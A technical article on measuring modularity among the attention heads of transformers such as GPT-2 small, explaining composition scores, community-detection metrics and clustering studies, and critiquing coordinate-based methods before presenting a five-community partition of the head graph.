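# Measuring modularity in transformers: attention heads, layers and the shared residual stream

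## Heads, layers and what it means for them to form modules

A network is modular to the degree that it divides into groups of parts that interact strongly within each group and weakly between groups, with each group doing a separable job. Neuroscientists have long asked how modular the brain is, and researchers now ask the same about the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current large language models. If a model handled some skill in a separable module, people could study, monitor or edit that module separately from the rest of the network. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, give robustness as another benefit, since damage to one module need not disable the whole network.

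It is hard to define a module in a transformer because the parts have no dedicated connections to each other. Every part reads its input from one shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output to that same vector, so the architecture doesn't separate the parts into groups.

### One token's path through the model

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but it is a good example because researchers have studied its internals many times. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total. It is a decoder-only model, which means it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens so far, and information moves only from earlier positions to later ones.

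The model looks up each token in the embedding, a table that holds one vector of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that runs through all the layers at each position. Each layer then adds to the stream twice, first the output of attention and then the output of an MLP (a small feedforward network).

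An attention head moves information between positions. It has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, each of size 768 × 64. The first three produce a query, a key and a value from the stream at every position, each 64 numbers long. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at each position up to $i$, divides by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average the values, and $W_O$ expands the 64 averaged numbers back into 768, which the head adds to the stream at $i$. The 12 heads of a layer work in parallel, so none of them uses the results of the other 11.

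The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its 3,072 neurons measures the stream along one direction, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of another direction back to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model then turns these scores into probabilities.

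Layer normalization complicates every read by centring and rescaling the stream before a head or MLP takes its input. Most of this step is a fixed linear operation, so analysts fold that part into the weights of the head or MLP. This leaves a single scaling factor per position.

### The stream as a sum

Since every change is an addition, the stream never stops being a plain sum. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that a layer receives at position $i$ as

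$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i),$$

where $c$ runs over all components in earlier layers and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ added at that position. Leaving constant bias terms aside, the final vector in GPT-2 small has 158 terms: two embeddings, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The unembedding is linear too, so Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can split every logit into one contribution per component.

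Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, information stays there until a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 3 can feed a head in layer 11 directly. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives the effective connection between the two layers, however many others separate them. They call these products virtual weights. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and every pair has a virtual connection of some size.

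Elhage and colleagues note that a head works in a small subspace of the residual stream, so two heads can easily write to separate directions and never interact. But the 144 heads of a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer cannot all stay separate. If each head used its full 64 dimensions, the heads of a single layer would already fill the 768-dimensional stream. Many heads put most of their strength into far fewer than 64 directions, so they overlap less than this arithmetic suggests. Even so, we should expect some leakage between any two groups of heads, and a module boundary in a transformer is likely to be a matter of degree.

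### The QK and OV matrices

The four matrices of a head matter only in pairs. Multiplying them out gives

$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V^{\top}.$$

The score that decides how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ is $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j / 8$, and the head's output at $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$, where $A_{ij}$ are the attention weights. So the QK matrix sets where the head attends and the OV matrix sets what it moves. In GPT-2 small both are 768 × 768 but have rank at most 64, meaning that they respond to at most 64 independent directions of the stream and ignore the rest. (Ferrando and colleagues write vectors as rows, which reverses the order of the factors. The objects are the same.)

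An earlier head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. Changes to the queries or keys affect where the later head attends, while changes to the values affect what it copies. Composition scores, computed from products of the two heads' matrices, quantify each kind of influence.

### Two circuits with known answers

A new method for finding modules needs something to be checked against. Two well-studied groups of heads usually serve.

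Induction heads continue repeated text. Suppose a passage mentions "Ada Quill" and later reaches "Ada" again. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head has already added to the stream at "Quill" the information that the preceding token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head forms a query for "Ada". Its key at "Quill" contains the previous-token information, so the query matches that key and the head attends to "Quill". Its OV matrix then copies "Quill" into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in toy models with two attention layers and no MLPs. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language could not help. The mechanism needs at least two layers, so any module that performs induction must span more than one layer. Wang identifies five induction heads in GPT-2 small from their behaviour.

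The other standard case is the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Given "Mary and John went out; John spoke to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues (a different Wang) traced the responsible heads by hand, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) counts 26 heads in the circuit. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. They pass a positional signal to four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject), which steer the queries of three name-mover heads away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

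Induction heads are part of the IOI circuit, so a method that sorts heads into non-overlapping groups cannot recover the induction and IOI circuits as two complete, separate groups. Researchers also found both circuits by starting from a behaviour and working backwards, so recovering them provides evidence about those two behaviours but little evidence about the heads in neither circuit.

### Structural and functional modularity

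Béna and Goodman distinguish structural modularity from functional modularity. A network is structurally modular if the parts within each group are much more densely connected to each other than to the rest of the network. It is functionally modular if the groups do specialized and distinct jobs. One kind can occur without the other.

A previous-token head could have strong connections to two later heads, one that uses its output to continue repeated passages and another that uses it to decide whether a comma should come next. Judged by their connections alone, the three would look like a module, but removing either later head would harm only that head's task, and the three would have no task in common. Heads can also share a task without being connected to each other. In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, several second-layer heads all did induction. Heads in the same layer run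 in parallel, so these could not be connected, and the only sign of their shared task in the wiring was the first-layer head that fed them all. GPT-2 small has 792 pairs of heads that cannot be connected because they are in the same layer.

Béna and Goodman tested how structural modularity relates to functional modularity by training small recurrent networks designed with two modules, each of which received an image of a digit. The network had to report one digit or the other depending on whether the two had the same parity, so in principle only one bit needed to cross between the modules. They varied the fraction $p$ of possible cross-links that were active. In the earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), two of their three measures of specialization began to rise only when $p$ fell below about 1%. With $p$ near 18%,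 the modules were still clearly visible in the wiring but had specialized little or not at all. This shows that visible structure does not guarantee separate function, though a threshold from networks this small can't be carried over to GPT-2.

The standard test for separate function in neuroscience is double dissociation: damage to one part impairs task A and spares task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, apply this test to recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. In one type of network, assigning individual neurons to two tasks and ablating them (removing their contribution) gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00, because the collateral damage outweighed any selective effect. The score rose to 0.37 when they found a rotation of the activity that separated the tasks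 and ablated the resulting subspaces, and a more flexible linear map gave 0.47. The tasks were therefore partly separable, but along directions that ran across many neurons.

That finding bears on transformers because the residual stream has no preferred axes. If the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Two tasks might therefore use the same heads but different directions of the stream, and no grouping of heads would reveal the separation. Saha and colleagues' evidence is weaker for language models, though. They checked whether sentences with similar meaning, or similar grammar, lay close together in the corresponding subspace, but they did not test whether removing a subspace made the model fail at a task.

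In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) disturbed groups of MLP neurons. When they disturbed the 3% of groups most tied to a function, the model's performance on that function fell close to random guessing. This result doesn't show whether attention heads divide as cleanly.

### Three numbers: Q, n-cut and ARI

To measure structural modularity, treat the components as nodes of a graph and the strength of each connection as a link weight $w_{ij}$. A community is a group of nodes with denser links to each other than to the rest. Modularity $Q$, which Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced, is the share of link weight that falls inside communities minus the share expected by chance. For weighted links it is

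$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j),$$

where $m$ is the total link weight, $k_i$ is the weight attached to node $i$ (its degree), and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 when the two nodes share a community and 0 otherwise. Grouping the terms by community gives a form that is easier to use by hand:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{m_c}{m} - \left(\frac{k_c}{2m}\right)^2\right],$$

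with $m_c$ the link weight inside community $c$ and $k_c$ the summed degree of its nodes.

Take two triangles, $abc$ and $def$, joined by one link from $c$ to $d$. There are seven links of weight 1. Each triangle has three links inside it, and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, which sum to 7. So

$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] = \frac{5}{14} \approx 0.36.$$

That may look low for such an obvious division. But the ceiling for $g$ equal groups is $1 - 1/g$, which is 0.5 here.

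Newman and Girvan report that $Q$ usually falls between about 0.3 and 0.7 in networks with community structure. They also warn that their algorithms return some division of any network, even a random one. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) adds that the best attainable $Q$ tends to grow with the size of the network and can be very high in random graphs. A $Q$ of 0.36 for a graph of heads therefore means little without the values for comparable random graphs. Researchers must also choose whether to include the direction of the edges, since earlier heads write to the residual stream and later ones read from it. Newman and Girvan often got better results by ignoring direction, while Béna and Goodman used a directed version of $Q$.

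The normalized cut, or n-cut, approaches the same graph from the other side and counts what a division severs:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{c} \frac{\text{cut}(c)}{k_c},$$

where $\text{cut}(c)$ is the link weight that leaves community $c$. Low values mean that the graph divides cleanly. The two triangles score $1/7 + 1/7 \approx 0.29$, against 1 for a two-way split that links ignore entirely. Because putting every node in one group cuts nothing and scores a perfect 0, n-cut can only compare divisions with the same number of groups.

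The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two divisions of the same nodes, for example one derived from weights and one from behaviour. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of nodes that group $i$ of the first division shares with group $j$ of the second, and let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the group sizes. With $A = \sum_i \binom{a_i}{2}$, $B = \sum_j \binom{b_j}{2}$ and $E = AB/\binom{n}{2}$ for $n$ nodes,

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - E}.$$

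The sum counts pairs of nodes that both divisions put in the same group, and $E$ is the number expected by chance. Identical divisions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Here are all three numbers for the triangle graph, with ARI measured against the division into triangles.

| Division | Q | n-cut | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $abc$ / $def$ | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1 |
| $ab$ / $cdef$ | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
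| all six together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving node $c$ to the wrong side lowers the ARI by two thirds. The unadjusted index, the fraction of node pairs that are together in both divisions or apart in both, is still 10 out of 15.

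## Why the method used for MLPs fails here, and which unit to measure instead

Both $Q$ and n-cut need a graph, so we first have to choose its nodes and links. In 2021, researchers studying image classifiers treated each neuron as a node and each weight as a link. That graph isn't useful for transformers, although the controls they used still are.

### Clustering the neurons of an image classifier

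*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) tests whether ordinary training produces groups of neurons that are strongly linked to one another. Its first experiments used MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, trained to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing. Here "MLP" means the whole network, not the part of a transformer layer with the same name.

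Every neuron, including the input pixels and the outputs, became a node in a graph. Two neurons in adjacent layers got a link of weight $A_{ij} = |w_{ij}|$, the absolute value of the weight between them. The graph had no other links and did not include the biases.

The next step was to divide the graph into $k = 12$ clusters with as low an n-cut as possible. Finding the very best division is computationally intractable, so they used spectral clustering, a standard approximation. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of node degrees, and let

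$$L = D^{-1}(D - A).$$

The algorithm computes the 12 eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Neuron $i$ has one entry in each eigenvector, and these 12 entries are its coordinates in a 12-dimensional space. K-means clustering then groups nearby points. If the graph had 12 completely separate pieces, each eigenvector would be constant on each piece, so all neurons in a piece would land on the same point. Weak links between the pieces spread these points out slightly, but k-means can still separate the groups.

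Dividing the resulting n-cut by 12 gives roughly the share of a cluster's link weight that goes to other clusters. If links fell at random across 12 equal clusters, that share would be 11/12 and the n-cut would be 11.

A few very large weights can make almost any graph look clustered. Filan and colleagues therefore made 50 copies of each trained network, shuffled the weights within each layer, and clustered the copies the same way. Shuffling preserves the distribution of the weights, including the number of zeros, but destroys their arrangement. A network that scores below all 50 copies has a p-value of 1/51, or about 0.02. They used 100 copies for the large networks trained on ImageNet.

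| Network | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 networks beat every copy |
| MLP, digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, pruned, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, pruned, L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | p = 0.01 |
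| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | p = 0.01 |

Pruning here means removing 90% of the weights during extra training. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and an L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero. The result holds for many networks but not all, and the differences are often small. Even in the pruned MLPs with dropout, which had the lowest n-cut of the MLPs in the table, about 70% of a typical cluster's link weight connected it to neurons outside the cluster, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. These networks are more clustered than chance, but their clusters are too interconnected to study in isolation. The result also depends on the number of clusters. When Filan and colleagues repeated the test on pruned MLPs with $k = 2$, no network was more clustered than all of its shuffled copies.

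They also tried to find out where the clusters come from. Networks trained to classify two different digits side by side and add them modulo 10 exceeded their shuffled copies in clusterability by more than networks that saw two digits of the same class did. This fits the idea that separate sub-tasks produce separate clusters. If so, networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of lines should also have been more clusterable than networks trained on either alone, but they weren't.

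The experiments with random labels also cast doubt on the idea. Networks that could not learn the labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, but all ten networks that memorized a smaller set without dropout were more clusterable than every one of their shuffled copies. Random labels contain no obvious sub-tasks, so clusters can apparently form in the weights without separable sub-tasks.

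### Testing whether the clusters specialize

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested the function of such clusters directly. They split each cluster by layer and compared every piece with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer. A piece was important if removing it greatly reduced the network's accuracy, and coherent if its neurons responded to the same thing. They measured coherence in several ways, including searching for an image that excited the whole piece at once and checking whether removing the piece reduced accuracy on some classes much more than on others.

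Two numbers summarize the comparison. The Fisher statistic is high when unusually many pieces rank near the top of their random groups, and it's about 0.98 when the clusters are no better than chance. The effect measure compares each piece with the mean of its random groups and averages the results, and a value of 1 means no difference.

The Fisher statistic and the effect measure sometimes gave different results for importance. In VGG-16, clusters from the weights scored 2.54 on the Fisher statistic and 1.21 on the effect measure, both indicating important clusters. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they scored 1.50 and only 0.68. Some groups in that network were very important, but the typical group mattered less than a random one, which a researcher who reported only the best clusters would miss.

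The clusters were usually coherent by the image test, but almost never by class. In VGG-16, the spread of damage across classes was smaller for true clusters than for random groups, with an effect measure of 0.79. So the neurons in a cluster tended to respond to related visual features, but removing them did not selectively break recognition of particular classes, which falls well short of a double dissociation. Hod and colleagues also built graphs from correlations between neurons' activity and found no clear advantage over using weights alone, an encouraging result for finding modules without running the network.

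### Almost every pair of heads has a link

In an MLP, the pattern of missing links between neurons helps a clustering algorithm a lot, because it is evidence about the network's structure. The digit classifier has about 1,800 neurons, and only about a quarter of all possible pairs are linked, because links join adjacent layers only. After pruning, between 2% and 3% of possible pairs are linked.

The head graph of GPT-2 small links every pair of heads in different layers, which is 9,504 pairs, or 92% of the total. Only heads in the same layer are unlinked. Any communities must therefore come from differences in link strength, so the method of scoring links matters far more than it did for MLPs.

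Keeping neurons as nodes would not avoid the problem, because the graph would also have to include the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, which everything passes through. Hod and colleagues faced a small version of this problem in ResNets, image classifiers whose layers also add their outputs to a running sum. When a unit fed several layers, they treated its input to each layer as a separate neuron. GPT-2 small reads the stream at 25 points (12 attention layers, 12 MLPs and the unembedding), so the same convention would produce 19,200 nodes and hide the fact that they are the same 768 coordinates read 25 times.

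### The coordinates of the stream are arbitrary

The coordinates of the residual stream also make poor nodes because no nonlinear function acts on each one separately between a writer and a reader. In an MLP, such a function acts on each neuron, so mixing two neurons together would change what the network computes. This makes the individual neuron a real unit. ResNets also apply such a function to each channel of their running sum, which is one reason the neuron method could make sense for them.

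A stream with two coordinates is enough to show the trouble. Suppose head A writes along $a = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and head B reads along $b = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. What B receives from A is the dot product of the two directions:

$$b \cdot a = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.$$

The heads are not connected at all. A graph of absolute weights, however, has a link of $1/\sqrt{2}$ from A to each coordinate and another of $1/\sqrt{2}$ from each coordinate to B. If we multiply along each path and add the two paths, we get

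$$|b_1||a_1| + |b_2||a_2| = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1,$$

which is as strong as a link between unit vectors can be. Now rotate the stream by 45 degrees, and rotate everything that reads or writes it to match. A writes along $(1, 0)$ and B reads along $(0, -1)$. The model behaves exactly as before and the true connection is still 0, but the graph of absolute weights now gives 0 as well. Other rotations give every value in between.

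Adding dimensions doesn't fix this problem. For two random directions in a 768-dimensional stream, the dot product is typically around 0.04 in size, while the absolute values of the coordinate products sum to about $2/\pi \approx 0.64$. Unrelated heads would therefore all appear strongly linked, and a clustering algorithm would be working mostly with noise.

The freedom to rotate is exact only after two steps of layer normalization have been folded into the weights, so it doesn't hold exactly for the raw weights in the model file. These steps, subtracting the mean and multiplying each coordinate by its own learned gain, depend on the choice of axes. The scaling factor that remains after folding depends only on the vector's length, which rotation doesn't change.

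Trained transformers also tend to have outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest. Training can favour particular axes even when the architecture doesn't, because common optimizers such as Adam adjust the step size for each weight separately. These outliers don't make the hundreds of other coordinates meaningful. They could even make the coordinate graph worse, because many unrelated heads might appear connected through the same few nodes.

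Composition scores avoid this problem by multiplying the writer's matrix by the reader's matrix and then taking the size of the product. Positive and negative contributions then cancel as they do in the model, and rotating the residual stream's basis doesn't change the score.

### Links that depend on the input

Even a correct product of matrices describes only what could pass between two heads. If head B has attention weights $A_{ij}$, it copies $A_{ij} W_{OV}\, \Delta(j)$ from an earlier head's output $\Delta(j)$. When the attention weight is near zero, B copies almost nothing, however large the product of the matrices is. For example, the link in the weights between a previous-token head and an induction head is equally strong for every passage, including those with no repeated text for the model to continue.

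The digit classifiers had a mild form of this problem, since a neuron with an output of zero passes nothing on. The problem is greater in attention, where the queries and keys together determine which positions are read from. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One piece of the model's query weights responded strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems". Yet it usually affected the output only when a word like "it" or "there" came before the verb, as in "there is", because the query needed a matching key earlier in the text.

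A weight-based graph is therefore a map of possible routes. It can't show how often the model uses them.

### A transformer clustered by its coordinates

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, applied a modified version of the neuron method to transformers. They worked with one weight matrix at a time, sorted its inputs and outputs into $k$ clusters, and measured the share of squared weight that stays within a cluster:

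$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{1}[i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same cluster}]}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

With $k$ equal clusters and no structure, clusterability $C$ should be about $1/k$, and it is 1 when the clusters are completely separate. The composition score is a different quantity that is often written with the same letter.

Pre-trained networks scored low. With two clusters, where chance is 0.5, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 scored about 0.6, and Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.60. Pythia-70m scored slightly below chance with four clusters (0.24, where chance is 0.25) and with eight (0.12, where chance is 0.125). Golechha and colleagues conclude that the clusters in pre-trained models are highly enmeshed.

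This conclusion is reasonable for the convolutional network, but the evidence for Pythia is much weaker. The Pythia and GPT-2 experiments use the input and output matrices of the MLPs, and one side of each matrix is made up of residual-stream coordinates. Even if a transformer's MLPs were perfectly modular, with each group of neurons reading its own separate subspace, a random rotation of the stream would spread each neuron's weights over all the coordinates and reduce $C$ to roughly $1/k$. We would therefore expect low scores from arbitrary axes whether or not the model is modular. The score of 0.60 for two clusters is also hard to interpret, because the chance value of 0.5 assumes clusters of equal size. With no structure at all, a split of 72% to 28% on both sides would give 0.6.

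Golechha and colleagues then fixed four equal blocks in advance and trained models to increase $C$ while also minimizing the usual loss. This changed the weights substantially. After two epochs of fine-tuning, Pythia-70m scored 0.97 with four clusters. A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition became completely clusterable in every component and still solved its task.

Training for modularity didn't produce specialization. In the CIFAR-10 network, some modules were both necessary and sufficient for recognizing a class such as trucks, but the modules of the ordinary network also specialized by class. Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma, a language model from Google, on chemistry questions. Its modules hardly specialized by topic with or without the modularity training, and the modular version performed worse. For GPT-2 small, they counted how many modules could each predict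 a given word without the others. They interpret the resulting graph in opposite ways in the main text and the appendix, so it doesn't show whether modularity led to specialization.

The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. After pruning every connection that a CIFAR-10 class did not need, the ordinary network kept about 61% more parameters than the modular one. The effect on MNIST was similar. The test did not cover language models because pruning them was too computationally demanding.

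Training made the MLP matrices in GPT-2 and Pythia modular, but it did not encourage modularity in attention. The attention heads could still carry information from any block of the residual stream to any other, so having four blocks in every MLP does not mean the network has four modules.

### Choosing the unit

If stream coordinates are the wrong nodes, something else has to take their place. There are several candidates, from coarse to fine.

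| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer | 12 | Combines heads that do different jobs |
| Heads sharing keys and values | No sharing, so 144 single heads | Heads in a group are not independent |
| Head | 144 | One head can have several jobs, and one job can involve several heads |
| Singular direction | 9,216 in the OV matrices | A direction need not match a function |
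| Parameter component | Not fixed in advance | Requires training, and reproduces the model imperfectly |

Like neurons in an MLP, heads can't be blended without changing what the model computes, because each head turns its own scores into attention weights with a nonlinear function. Rotating the stream doesn't blend them. Inside a head, however, the 64 query and key dimensions are as arbitrary as the stream's coordinates, because a change to $W_Q$ can cancel a matching change to $W_K$. Such changes leave the QK and OV matrices the same, so these matrices are safe to compare.

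Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. This sharing makes the heads' links to earlier components that write to the residual stream similar by construction, so a clustering algorithm could group the heads into a module that merely reflects the architecture. For such models, it is safer to treat each group as one node, or to compare the result with random graphs that keep the groups intact.

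Sharing may also affect where functions end up. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a language model with multi-head latent attention, a related design that derives the keys and values of all the heads in a layer from one compressed vector. It reports that all five induction heads detected among 192 heads were in layer 12, and proposes that heads which need coordinated keys and values form more easily around the same compressed vector. Five heads in one model are too few to establish this hypothesis.

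Layers are easy to define, and researchers can remove, swap or repeat them whole. But they are too coarse for finding groups of heads, because induction needs at least two layers and most layers contain heads with different functions.

Singular directions are finer than heads. Singular value decomposition writes an OV matrix as

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{r=1}^{64} \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^{\top},$$

where term $r$ reads the stream along $v_r$, writes along $u_r$, and has strength $\sigma_r$. These directions turn with the stream when it rotates, so they don't depend on the choice of axes. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses them to look inside head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), one of the name-mover heads in the IOI circuit. Different directions appeared to handle different functions, including how prominent an entity is and the start of a sequence. If so, assigning head 9.6 to a single module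 would hide part of what it does. The decomposition chooses its directions by strength and by being perpendicular to each other, however, and a model has no obligation to arrange its functions that way.

Bushnaq and colleagues used the model's behaviour to identify the units. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one. They then trained the pieces so that only a few were needed on any input, and removing any combination of the others should change the output little, even if the combination was chosen to disrupt it. The model has six heads per layer, and a piece of an attention matrix could sit in one head or extend over all six. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, of which about 205 were needed at a typical position.

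Most of the query and key pieces in layer 1, the second layer, had some weight in every head, but that alone proves little because the method allows pieces to spread across heads. Ablation gave better evidence. Head 1 of that layer looked like a standard previous-token head, but several of its neighbours also attended to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed a single query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all of these heads. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. So one mechanism seems to produce this behaviour across several heads, and a search for a single previous-token head would find only the most obvious part of it.

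Only about 60% of the same head's attention went to the previous token. Some of the rest went to punctuation and line breaks, through a different key piece that again acted in most of the layer's heads. The query piece for linking verbs was more concentrated, with most of its weight in head 3, a smaller share in head 5 and very little elsewhere. Heads therefore work better as units for some behaviours than for others.

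These results come from one layer of one small model, so they don't show how often heads in GPT-2 small share their work in this way. That model also encodes position differently from GPT-2 small, which may matter for a behaviour defined by distance. The pieces only approximate the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces their method marked as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training.

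Results from finer units can still agree with the familiar account of heads. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes weights in a similar way and traces the IOI circuit through heads 3.0, 8.6 and 9.6. In head 3.0, one component responded mainly to "John" and contributed most to the attention from the second "John" back to the first. Ablating it significantly reduced that attention. Components in head 8.6 then passed a name-suppressing signal to the queries of head 9.6, much as Kevin Wang and colleagues had described. However, the decomposition did not reveal any component specific to "Mary".

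Heads are still the best unit for a first map of GPT-2 small. There are few enough to inspect one by one, the architecture defines them without extra training, and the known circuits that the map can be checked against are lists of heads. The drawback is that a division into separate groups must put each head in exactly one group. When a head falls between two groups, or ablating it harms two unrelated tasks, the next step is to split it into directions or parameter components and see whether different ones do the two jobs.

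## Dividing the head graph into communities, and checking that they are real

Wang built a graph of GPT-2 small's attention heads from the model's weights alone, by scoring every pair of heads and linking the strongest pairs. A community-detection algorithm then divided the graph into five communities. It would also have found communities in a random graph, so the hard part is working out whether these five reflect real structure in the model.

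### Choosing which links to keep

Wang's link strength is the composition score,

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F},$$

where $W$ is the writer's OV matrix, $R$ is a matrix of the reader, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For influence on the reader's keys, $R$ is its QK matrix. For queries it is the transpose of that matrix, and for values it is the OV matrix. Each of the 9,504 pairs therefore has three scores, one per channel, which makes 28,512 candidate links.

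If the writer's directions were randomly oriented relative to the reader's, $C^2$ would average exactly $1/768$, which puts the chance level of the score $C$ at around 0.036. Keeping every pair that scores well above this level would give a graph too dense to be much better than the one we started with, because training moves almost all pairs away from chance. Averaged over the three channels, 47% of GPT-2 small's pairs lie at least two standard deviations above chance, compared with 2% in a randomly initialized copy. The query channel alone would link 61% of all pairs.

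Wang therefore compares each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind. The candidates fall into 33 groups, one for each channel and each distance in layers between writer and reader. Within a group, each score becomes a robust z-score,

$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the group's scores from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution. The usual mean and standard deviation would work badly here, because the few very strong pairs inflate the standard deviation by up to five times. When Wang tried them, 61% of the links disappeared.

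The last step converts each z-score to a p-value and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of kept links that are due to chance. For each channel, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest of the $m = 9{,}504$ p-values is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and keeps the $k$ links with the smallest p-values. If $k$ is 350, for example, the cutoff is about 0.0018. If every pair in the channel were ordinary, 17 or 18 would pass this cutoff by chance, which is 5% of 350. Across the three channels, this step keeps 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates.

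A "fluke" here means a pair that is ordinary for its channel and distance. The 5% rate doesn't measure how many links the model uses. A pair that scores far above the chance level still gets no link if most pairs like it score just as high.

The graph also can't show whether distant heads are more strongly coupled in general, because each pair is compared only with pairs at the same distance, using that distance's own median and spread. Wang concludes that communication is long-range because the share of pairs with a link rises from 6.4% for adjacent layers to 12.5% for heads 11 layers apart, but this rise shows only that exceptional pairs are more common at long distances. When couplings are measured against the chance level instead, the strong ones are concentrated between heads in layers 2 to 6 and the heads one to three layers after them.

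### Running a community algorithm

Wang links two heads if at least one of their three channels passed the test, and weights the link by the number of channels that passed. The links are undirected. The graph has 717 links among 133 heads, and the other 11 heads have no links.

There are far too many ways to divide 133 heads to try them all, so Wang uses the Louvain algorithm, which looks for a division with high modularity $Q$:

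1. Put every head in a community of its own.
2. Visit the heads in random order. Move each one to the neighbouring community that raises $Q$ the most, or leave it if no move helps. Repeat until nothing moves.
3. Merge each community into a single node, add up the link weights between communities, and go back to step 2. Stop when $Q$ no longer rises.

When a node on its own joins community $c$, the change in $Q$ is

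$$\Delta Q = \frac{w_{ic}}{m} - \frac{k_i k_c}{2m^2},$$

where $w_{ic}$ is the link weight between the node and the community, and the other symbols are as in the formula for $Q$. In the earlier graph of two triangles, suppose $a$ and $b$ have already joined. Node $c$ gains $2/7 - 12/98 \approx 0.16$ by joining them, and only $1/7 - 9/98 \approx 0.05$ by crossing the bridge to $d$, so it completes its own triangle.

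The Louvain algorithm can produce a community whose parts have no links to each other. The Leiden algorithm prevents this by adding a refinement step before each merge, which makes it a sensible default. But both algorithms are based on modularity, as *Modularity and random graphs* (2025) notes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the communities are real.

Infomap instead looks for groups of heads in which a walker following links at random stays for a long time. It can use the direction of links, which suits a graph whose links run from heads that write to heads that read. However, these links all go from earlier to later layers, so the walker gets stuck after at most 11 steps and has to restart, and the restart rule can influence the communities. The spectral clustering that Filan and colleagues used requires choosing the number of groups in advance.

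### The five communities of GPT-2 small

Wang's main partition has communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with $Q = 0.283$. Because Louvain visits heads in random order, Wang ran it with ten random seeds. Nine runs gave five communities and one gave six. The adjusted Rand index between the main partition and the other nine averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67, so most heads stay in the same community across runs and a minority change.

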